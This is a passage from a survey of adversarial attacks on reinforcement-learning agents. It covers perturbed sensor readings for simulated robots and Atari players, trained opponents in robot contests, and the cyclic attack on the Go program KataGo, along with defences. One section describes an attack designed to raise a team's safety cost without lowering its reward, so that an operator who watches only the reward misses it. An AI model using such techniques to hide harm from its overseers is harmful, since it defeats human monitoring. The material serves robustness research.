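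Their method also limits how much the adapting player can lose to a rational opponent. This matters in real play because a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) also trains a poker player to profit from opponents' mistakes. A tester with a frozen victim doesn't need a limit on losses, because the victim cannot exploit the adversary's weaknesses.

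Both LBR and the learned best response require a complete list of what the victim might be hiding. That is easy with 1,326 two-card hands but impossible in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses a neural network to guess the hidden pieces. An adversary could do the same, although its guesses would be imperfect.

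Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major titles than any other Stratego player. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, and spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. This is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays well, but much weaker evidence about how it would do against a worst-case opponent, since a trained adversary could play millions of games against the frozen program.

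## Learned sensor attacks on simulated robots and Atari players

Unlike a poker adversary, which has to guess the victim's cards, the adversary in a sensor attack knows the true state. The victim acts on a reading that the adversary has slightly altered. The alteration does not itself change the state, so falsifying a robot's measured joint angle, for example, does not move the joint.

### False observations as actions

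In the *state-adversarial MDP*, the model of sensor attacks from the first section, the adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the paper discussed in that section, introduced the model. For robots and images, B(s) is usually a box around the true observation, in which each number may be off by at most ε, the attack's *budget*.

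Against a fixed policy π, the best attack is the optimal policy of an MDP with these transitions and average rewards:

T̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) T(s′ | s, a)

R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a | ŝ) R(s, a)

where both sums run over the victim's actions a.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the result on a grid small enough to solve exactly. The victim receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target, which ends the run, and −1 each time it steps on a trap. The adversary can shift the victim's perceived position by one cell. Without an attack, the victim walks to the target. An attacker that only spoiled each move might just keep the victim away from the target, for a total reward of 0. The optimal adversary instead steers the victim into a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the victim's total reward as minus infinity,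 which is correct without discounting, but with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the total cannot fall below −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

The victim in this example fails because its policy treats every position reading as correct. Neural network errors don't contribute to the failure, because the victim uses an exact table.

Planning ahead can also change which false reading is best now. Suppose a victim stands at a junction with three exits. Going straight earns 10. Going left earns 6, which the attacker cannot reduce. Going right leads along a ledge to a reward of 9, but a single false reading on the ledge would make the victim step off and lose 10. An attacker that relies on the victim's own value estimates sends it left, because 6 is the lowest of the three. An attacker that uses dynamic programming works backward from the ledge, finds that going right is worth −10 under attack, and sends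 the victim right. The victim's value estimates mislead the first attacker because they don't account for later interference.

### Learning the perturbation directly

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues replace dynamic programming with PPO, a policy search method. A neural network takes the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, and the program clips s + Δ to the permitted box before showing it to the victim. Later papers call this attack *SA-RL*. It is a black-box attack, because the adversary needs the true state and the victim's reward at each step but not the victim's network or gradients.

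The number of possible actions is a serious obstacle because the adversary has to choose a value for every value the victim observes. The simulated robots in Zhang and colleagues' tests observe between 11 and 111 values, but a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288. Even if the adversary only pushed each value to one of its two limits, it would have 2^11 = 2,048 choices for the simplest robot and about 10^3,699 for the image.

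Policy search avoids listing every choice available to the adversary, but it relies on trying random variations. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out inside the victim's network, so almost every trial produces the same behaviour and reward, leaving the adversary little to learn from.

### Choosing the victim's action and leaving the pixels to a gradient

An Atari player may observe thousands of pixels, but it has at most 18 actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use this difference to shrink the adversary's problem. A sensor attack matters only through its effect on the victim's actions, so their method, *PA-AD*, splits the work between two parts:

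- The *director* is a learned policy. It looks at the true state and decides how the victim's action should change.
- The *actor* involves no reinforcement learning. It uses the gradient of the victim's network to find a permitted false observation that produces this change. (It has nothing to do with the actor in actor-critic methods.)

If the victim always picks its highest-scoring action, the director selects a target action, and the actor looks for the image that raises that action's score furthest above the others. If the victim samples its action from a distribution, the director outputs a direction d with one entry per action. The entries of d add up to zero because raising the probability of one action must lower the probability of others. The actor then moves the victim's action probabilities as far as it can in direction d. For robots with continuous actions, the director selects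 a target action, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows.

The adversary loses nothing by pushing the victim's action probabilities as far as it can. If it changes them in a single state and moves them steadily in one direction, the victim's value rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. So if a small push hurts the victim, a larger one in the same direction hurts at least as much. The director therefore only has to learn which way to push.

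Sun and colleagues prove that the best director induces the best possible sensor attack, for any budget. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the victim's fixed policy, that the actor solves its optimization problem exactly, and that the director is optimal for the resulting MDP. The proof also assumes that the state and action sets are finite. In practice, gradient steps may stop at a poor solution, and a director trained by deep reinforcement learning may be far from optimal. The director must still process the full image, since the method shrinks only its action set.

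### Tests on robots

Both papers tested attacks on the same kinds of victim in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The victims were trained with PPO and earn reward mainly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The table shows average returns over 50 runs.

| Task | Numbers observed | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
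|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD (maximal action difference) and Robust Sarsa work one step at a time. MAD picks the false observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most. Robust Sarsa first learns the value of each action for the victim, then steers the victim toward low-value actions. Against HalfCheetah and Ant, these attacks cut the victim's return to a small fraction of normal, while the learned attacks drove it below zero. Zhang and colleagues observed victims running in the wrong direction.

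Random noise is a poor test of robustness. The simulated Ant robot lost only 7% of its return when its sensor readings contained random errors of up to 0.15, but carefully chosen errors within the same limit made its return negative.

With perfect training, SA-RL and PA-AD would both find an optimal attack, so any gap between their results shows that at least one did not. On Hopper, the victim scored 476 points more under SA-RL than under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, it scored 304 points more under PA-AD, even though only PA-AD had access to the victim's network. A tester who can run both attacks should do so and report the lower return.

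Learned attacks also need a lot of tuning. For each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the one that gave the victim the lowest average return. Choosing the lowest of many noisy averages makes an attack look a little stronger than it is. For one hardened Hopper, returns had a standard deviation of 791 across runs, so an average over 50 runs has a standard error of about 112. If 150 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be about 290 points too low. Testing the chosen adversary again on fresh runs removes this bias. Test libraries such as RoAd-RL and Gimitest, both from 2026, can reduce the amount of code a tester has to write, but the tester still has to decide how many adversaries to train.

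### Tests on Atari players

The next table shows some of Sun and colleagues' results against DQN, a Q-learning player that chooses its moves from images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Best per-step attack" is the lowest return among four methods that plan only one step ahead. Two make the victim's highest-rated action less likely, one steers the victim toward its lowest-rated action, and one is MAD.

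| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best per-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did hardly any better than random noise, as expected from a method that has no way to identify which pixels matter. SA-RL and PA-AD had the same number of training steps, so the result shows that SA-RL learns slowly from images, but not that it could never succeed. PA-AD reduced scores on Pong and RoadRunner to the minimum possible. On Seaquest it barely improved on the best per-step attack, so planning ahead doesn't always help much.

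These budgets are all smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels spaced about 0.0039 apart. The Pong budget of 0.0002 is a twentieth of a level, and even the Boxing budget is only about a quarter. Rounding the altered image back to 8 bits would erase every attack in the table. The adversary would therefore have to alter the image inside the victim's software, after the software has converted it to decimal numbers. The results show how sensitive the networks are, but someone could not necessarily beat these players by tampering with a camera or a screen.

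### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues also used their attack to train more robust victims. Their method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), uses PPO to update the victim against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against a fixed victim, and repeats.

The victim's half is harder than the adversary's, which is an ordinary MDP when the victim is fixed. Even against a fixed sensor adversary, the victim cannot see the true state, so its best action may depend on past observations. In the grid example, a controller with eight memory states restored almost all of the victim's reward against the adversary that had trapped it. ATLA therefore works better when the victim has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The strongest version also penalizes the victim if small changes in an observation cause large changes in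 its action.

Sun and colleagues later attacked this strongest version with PA-AD. They then trained a new victim against PA-AD, a method they call PA-ATLA. In the table, "original tests" means the lowest return under the six kinds of attack in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

| Task | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, original tests | ATLA, under PA-AD | PA-ATLA, no attack | PA-ATLA, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
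| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 2,986 |

ATLA helped a great deal. Under the original tests, an ordinary Ant scored −872 and the ATLA version scored 3,765. But more than a hundred trained adversaries had missed an attack that cuts the ATLA version's score to 220. The original result was therefore a valid but very loose lower bound on the victim's vulnerability. There is no reason to assume that the last column shows the true worst case either.

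A victim can become specialized to the attack it trains against. In Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Sun and colleagues rank victims by their average return across several attacks, which can hide this kind of weakness. An Ant trained with the smoothness penalty alone averaged 2,855 even though PA-AD drove it to −1,296. The lowest return is a better measure of worst-case performance.

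Hardening a victim takes more training. ATLA used 5 million simulation steps for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, though Ant used 10 million with either method. Results also varied so much between training runs that Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each method and reported the one with median robustness. The hardened victims usually performed somewhat worse in normal conditions. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, fell from 7,117 to 6,157.

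### Bounding the worst case without an adversary

A defender who knows the victim's network can try to prove that no permitted reading changes its action. The simplest technique, *interval bound propagation*, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the readings x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 may each be off by 0.1. The output lies between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Each later layer takes the previous layer's ranges as its inputs. If the lowest possible score of the chosen action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no attack within the budget can change the action.

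The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method lets every unit take its worst value at once, even when no single observation could produce that combination. Tighter methods, called *convex relaxations*, track some of the links between units but need more computation. The 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues uses such methods during training to make the victim's actions more stable.

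Proving that one action is safe is much easier than proving that a whole run is. If the game has no randomness and the method certifies the victim's action at every step, the attack changes neither the run nor its score. A single uncertified step could send the victim to a state the normal run never reached. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of certification, only about 37% of 1,000-step runs would be fully certified. In a game with randomness, the defender would need to certify every state the victim might reach.

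A cruder guarantee covers all states at once. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no false reading can shift more than a fraction D of the victim's action probability. Moving that much probability from the best action to the worst costs at most D / (1 − γ) in future reward. The adversary can do this at every step, so the total loss is at most

D / (1 − γ)²

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on Observations* proves a bound of this kind. With γ = 0.99, the victim can earn at most 100, and the bound on its loss is 10,000 × D. The bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.01, because it then allows the victim to lose everything it could earn. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if D is at most 0.001.

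A third approach combines these network bounds with dynamic programming. For each state, the defender computes a set A_B(s) that contains every action an attack could cause, and solves

V(s) = min over a in A_B(s) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

If the set is too large, V is too pessimistic, so an exact solution would still be a valid guarantee. Liang, Sun and colleagues' *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) trains victims with an estimate of this worst-case value, so it doesn't need to train a separate adversary. But when there are too many states for a table, a neural network has to estimate V, and its estimate can be too high or too low, so the result is no longer a guarantee.

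### Must robust victims perform worse?

In the original state-adversarial MDP, robustness and ordinary performance can conflict. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the conflict disappears in theory. The attacker is limited to false observations that leave the optimal action unchanged, so the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack.

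This assumption is plausible for invisible changes to an image, but it fails in the grid example, where the neighbouring cell may call for a different move. Even where the assumption holds, training may not find the shared optimum. Li and colleagues compared ordinary policy search with training against the strongest adversary:

| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
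|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training improved the worst case in every task but reduced normal performance by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the search process. Policy gradient methods stop at any policy that no small change improves, and a very strong adversary creates many such policies by punishing the first steps toward a better one. The controllers that learned to do nothing in the pendulum experiments got stuck in a similar way. Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, moderates the adversary's strength during training and achieved better returns than plain adversarial training both with and without attacks.

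The size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. With the same budget, a HalfCheetah agent trained with PA-ATLA scored 6,289 without an attack and 3,840 under the worst attack, far above both figures for adversarial training in Li and colleagues' table. The two papers ran their tests separately, but a gap that large makes it unlikely that robustness requires as large a loss as in the table.

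### Victims with a memory of past images

More recent attacks target victims that rely on more than the current image. DreamerV3, for example, learns a *world model*, an internal simulation of its environment, and updates a memory with each new frame. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIVA* that this memory weakens attacks that treat each frame separately, because unrelated changes to successive frames tend to cancel out.

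To prepare, the attack runs the victim normally and, for each of 600 frames, uses eight gradient steps to find pixel changes that lower the victim's estimate of its future reward. These changes form a table with 600 rows, one per frame, and 12,288 columns. *Singular value decomposition*, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, reduces it to 32 basic patterns. During the attack, the program chooses only how strongly to apply each pattern and blends each choice with the previous one so that the changes build up in the victim's memory.

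With a budget of 24/255 (about 0.094), CIVA cut the victim's return on a simulated walking task from 952 to 704 and its Pong score from 21 to 3. The best of the five other attacks reduced them to 731 and 7. CIVA's effect depended heavily on the choice of patterns. On the walking task, it reduced the return by 26%, compared with 7% for the same method with 32 random patterns and 13% for unrestricted changes to all the pixels. Wang and colleagues averaged over only five runs per method, so the small lead on the walking task is weak evidence that CIVA is the stronger attack there.

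The comparison may also be unfair to PA-AD, which scored 787 and 17, because the rules let attackers prepare only on normal runs, while PA-AD's director learns from the results of its attacks. DreamerV3 does seem much harder to mislead than the older players, since CIVA's budget was about 470 times the budget PA-AD used to reduce DQN to −21 in Pong. But CIVA is not a worst-case attack, because it relies on the victim's own value estimates and so would make the same mistake at the junction as any other per-step attacker. A policy trained to choose the 32 pattern strengths could plan ahead, and SA-RL has already handled 111 action dimensions on Ant.

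### Attacks on teams with safety rules

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) attacks teams of cooperating agents, such as drones, that have learned to complete a task while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The adversary falsifies the observations of a few randomly chosen agents. It tries to raise the team's safety cost without lowering its task reward, so that an operator who monitors only the reward would not notice the attack.

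Like PA-AD, the attack first chooses actions for the compromised agents and then uses gradients to find false observations that make them take those actions. It chooses the actions jointly using an estimate of the future safety cost, rather than with a learned director, and assumes that the other agents will respond, within certain limits, in whatever way reduces that cost the most. The attack produced higher safety costs than earlier observation attacks while preserving the task reward. Its assumption about the other agents is more cautious than necessary when the whole team is frozen. Their policies already determine their responses, so an adversary trained against the actual team could exploit responses that are far from ideal.

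Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost. The limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents, so doubling ε doubles the limit, while compromising four agents instead of two quadruples it. The actual damage may grow more slowly than the limit.

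## Trained opponents in simulated robot contests and in Go

In a two-player contest, an attacker that can't tamper with the victim's sensors can still change what the victim observes by moving its own body or placing its own stones. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots that were worse than humans at their sports, and later on a Go program far stronger than any human player.

### Winning without standing up

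Gleave and colleagues attacked players that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained by *self-play*, in which a player learns by competing against earlier versions of its opponent. The players met in the MuJoCo simulator in four contests:

- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. The victim is the runner.
- In *Kick and Defend*, the victim takes a penalty kick and the adversary keeps goal. The goalkeeper has to stay near the goal.
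- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other falls.
- *Sumo Ants* has the same rules but uses four-legged robots.

The victims no longer learn, so each contest is an ordinary MDP for the adversary. The adversary controls only its own joints and cannot read the victim's network. It trained with PPO for 20 million time steps, 1.5% to 2.9% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion steps used to train the victims. A run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The only reward came at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

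In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponents did.

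To check whether any strange opponent would have confused these victims, Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, but 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, presumably because the kicker often misses on its own. A high win rate in Kick and Defend is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack.

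### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The adversary might have won by getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed value, a typical starting position. They did not retrain the runner. The table shows how often each blocker won:

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

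Against a normal blocker, the runner did worse when it could not see its opponent. Against the adversary, blinding the runner in this way took it from losing 86% of matches to winning 99%. The runner could therefore get past the adversary to the finish line, and seeing the adversary's body had made it fall.

An ideal reasoner can ignore information that doesn't help, so seeing more should never hurt it against a fixed opponent, but a trained network may not ignore such information. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity of 128 units in the victims' networks and fitted a probability model to the patterns that a normal opponent produced. The adversary produced the least likely patterns under this model. Random movement produced patterns that were only slightly more likely, yet it almost never beat the runner. Unfamiliar input is therefore not enough to make the victim fail, and the adversary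 had found a particularly harmful kind.

Blinding the runner is not a practical defence, because a normal blocker beats a blinded runner 78% of the time. An adversary trained against a blinded runner could also learn to obstruct it physically.

### The number of observed dimensions

Image classifiers seem to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues predicted that a victim would likewise be easier to fool when the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. The adversary controls the numbers that give its own joint positions, 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. As predicted, the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans.

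This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the two robots differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, so the ant may stay upright even when the adversary disrupts its policy. A better test would keep the victim's body the same and vary how many of the adversary's joints it can observe.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further. One version trained only against the adversary, and a second trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each match. Both versions reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The first version lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. The second lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, compared with 48% before retraining.

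When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had. They also beat the original runner. They won differently, though, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining seems to have made the runner harder to confuse, but it did not improve its worst known result. Gleave and colleagues suggest training against a growing pool of varied adversaries.

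### Follow-up attacks on simulated players

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum contests because an uncooperative partner may hurt even the best policy in a shared task such as driving. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Guo and colleagues later extended the attack to games that are not zero-sum. Wu and colleagues strengthened the attack by targeting the parts of the observation to which the victim is most sensitive.

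The same paper points out that an attack on a cooperative team may succeed just because taking over one member leaves the team a player short. It makes this criticism of Adversarial Minority Influence, an attack in which a few compromised members try to sway the rest. A fair test would compare the adversary with a teammate that does nothing, much as Gleave and colleagues compared their adversary with a motionless opponent.

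*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to design the adversary's rewards. It also concentrates the attack on critical states, where one bad action by the victim does the most damage. This could help when the adversary's wins are too rare to learn from. But the adversary also receives the victim's observations, which a real opponent usually wouldn't have.

### Go and KataGo

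Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. If a connected group of stones has no empty point next to it, the opponent captures it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361 board positions, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Rules against repeating an earlier position mean that the full state also includes part of the game's history. Dynamic programming over all of these states is impossible.

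Timbers and colleagues had already trained a best response to a copy of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the copy was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, and it is limited to a set number of *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman with more than about 128 visits.

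The attacker had *gray-box* access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not see the weights or compute gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

### Searching with a model of the victim

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will choose its best move, which is a poor assumption for an adversary because it rules out traps. Suppose a move wins unless the victim finds the one correct reply, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 5%. Ordinary search treats the move as a loss, but a search that uses the victim's actual probabilities estimates a 95% chance of winning.

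Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search, much as Timbers and colleagues did. When it is the victim's turn in an imagined continuation, their *adversarial MCTS* (A-MCTS) asks KataGo's network for its move probabilities and draws a move from them. When it is the adversary's turn, it picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α p(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

where x is the current position, V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions searched after c, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's own network gives to c, and α is a constant. S counts the positions searched in each branch, leaving out those where the victim is to move unless the game has ended. As in the search used on ACAS X, moves that the search has tried less often get a larger bonus. Here the bonus also depends on the network's opinion of the move, so the search wastes little time on obviously bad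 ones.

Sampling the victim's moves directly from its network is fast, but it ignores the victim's search and so underestimates a victim that looks ahead. Wang and colleagues call this version A-MCTS-S, for "sample". A-MCTS-R, for "recursive", runs the victim's entire search every time the victim is to move. This models the victim exactly, apart from the randomness of the search, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, a search that took one second would take over an hour.

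An intermediate version, A-MCTS-S++, copies KataGo's step of averaging its network's output over rotations and reflections of the board before it moves. This takes up to eight times as much computation as A-MCTS-S, but A-MCTS-S++ won no more often in the tests.

### A curriculum of victims

The adversary's network started from random weights, so it would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength victim, as Timbers and colleagues' adversary seems to have done in chess. Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting with weak early versions of KataGo, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training.

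In the main attack, the adversary faced 11 versions of KataGo in order of strength, all without search, and moved to the next version once it won more than half of its games. It then faced the strongest version with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of games to advance. The adversary also learned from games it lost, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict other facts about a game, such as which player ends up with each point.

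The adversary trained only on its own moves in these games, because training on the victim's moves as well would have taught it to imitate the victim. Its network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with the victim's 40. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

### The passing attack and the scoring objection

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for training KataGo. It secured a small corner and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring for those areas, so the adversary won.

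As in Timbers and colleagues' Go attack, human scoring would have reversed the result. Critics suggested that KataGo had passed because it was playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and that the network receives the rules as an input. The rules used in the attack were also at least as common in its training as any other set. KataGo therefore made a mistake under the rules it was playing by. But the critics have a point, since a player can misjudge when to pass and still understand the stones on the board well.

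The researchers then patched this weakness by hand, letting KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lie inside territory it cannot lose. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning about 46% of its games against it.

The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, neither player can move in a certain area without losing stones, and the right choice is to pass, but the patched program has to move. Another adversary learned to beat the patched program by setting up such positions, but it lost to the original program. A fair test of the next attack therefore had to include the original program.

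### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. This adversary won by capturing a large group of stones, without the passing trick, so the scoring objection does not apply. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside first, but it doesn't take them. Its network typically gives it a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

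The table shows this adversary's results:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps the victim only slowly. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games. It played only 50 games at this setting, so the 95% interval for its loss rate runs from about 58% to 84%. These games also split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in a single thread.

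A-MCTS-S produced all these results, although it models the victim as playing without search. This inaccuracy matters less here because the victim's search relies on the same network, which misevaluates the ring in most of the positions searched. The passing attack depended much more on an accurate model of the victim. Against a victim with only 8 visits, it won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R.

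Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. Their estimate was a lower bound, and some of the same researchers later put the share at 10%. A version of the adversary from about halfway through its training won 94% of games against the patched victim with 4,096 visits.

The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. Enough training could also produce an opponent that beats KataGo by playing better Go, but this adversary loses even to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals.

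### Human players and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against several strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

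The trained adversary won less often against programs it had not trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. But because the adversary loses to amateurs, any steady rate of wins against superhuman programs suggests that they share a weakness. Pelrine's results are stronger evidence, because he could adapt the attack to his opponent.

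### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, started adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. About 0.08% of its practice games began from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

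Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. The second, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

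They trained new adversaries against each defended program. "Compute" is the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the victim.

| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
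| | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated training | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New "atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Same "atari" adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

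All but one of these adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack. The rings differed in size and in what they enclosed, but a human would find them about equally easy to deal with. The defended programs had learned to handle the versions they trained on but failed on others.

The exception was the gift attack, which exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The victim needlessly gives away two stones and needs to capture one in return, but the rule forbids the capture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. More search helps considerably against this attack because the mistake is only a few moves deep.

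Iterated training gave better protection than its worst results suggest. The last adversary in the series had trained against every earlier version of the victim, and an outside attacker would not have access to those versions. The atari adversary, which trained against only the finished victim, won 4% of games when that victim had 4,096 visits. Training the atari adversary took 5% of the compute used to train the victim, but that total includes all of the victim's ordinary Go training. The defence itself added about 6,600 V100 days, and the atari adversary took 1,401, or about 21% of that.

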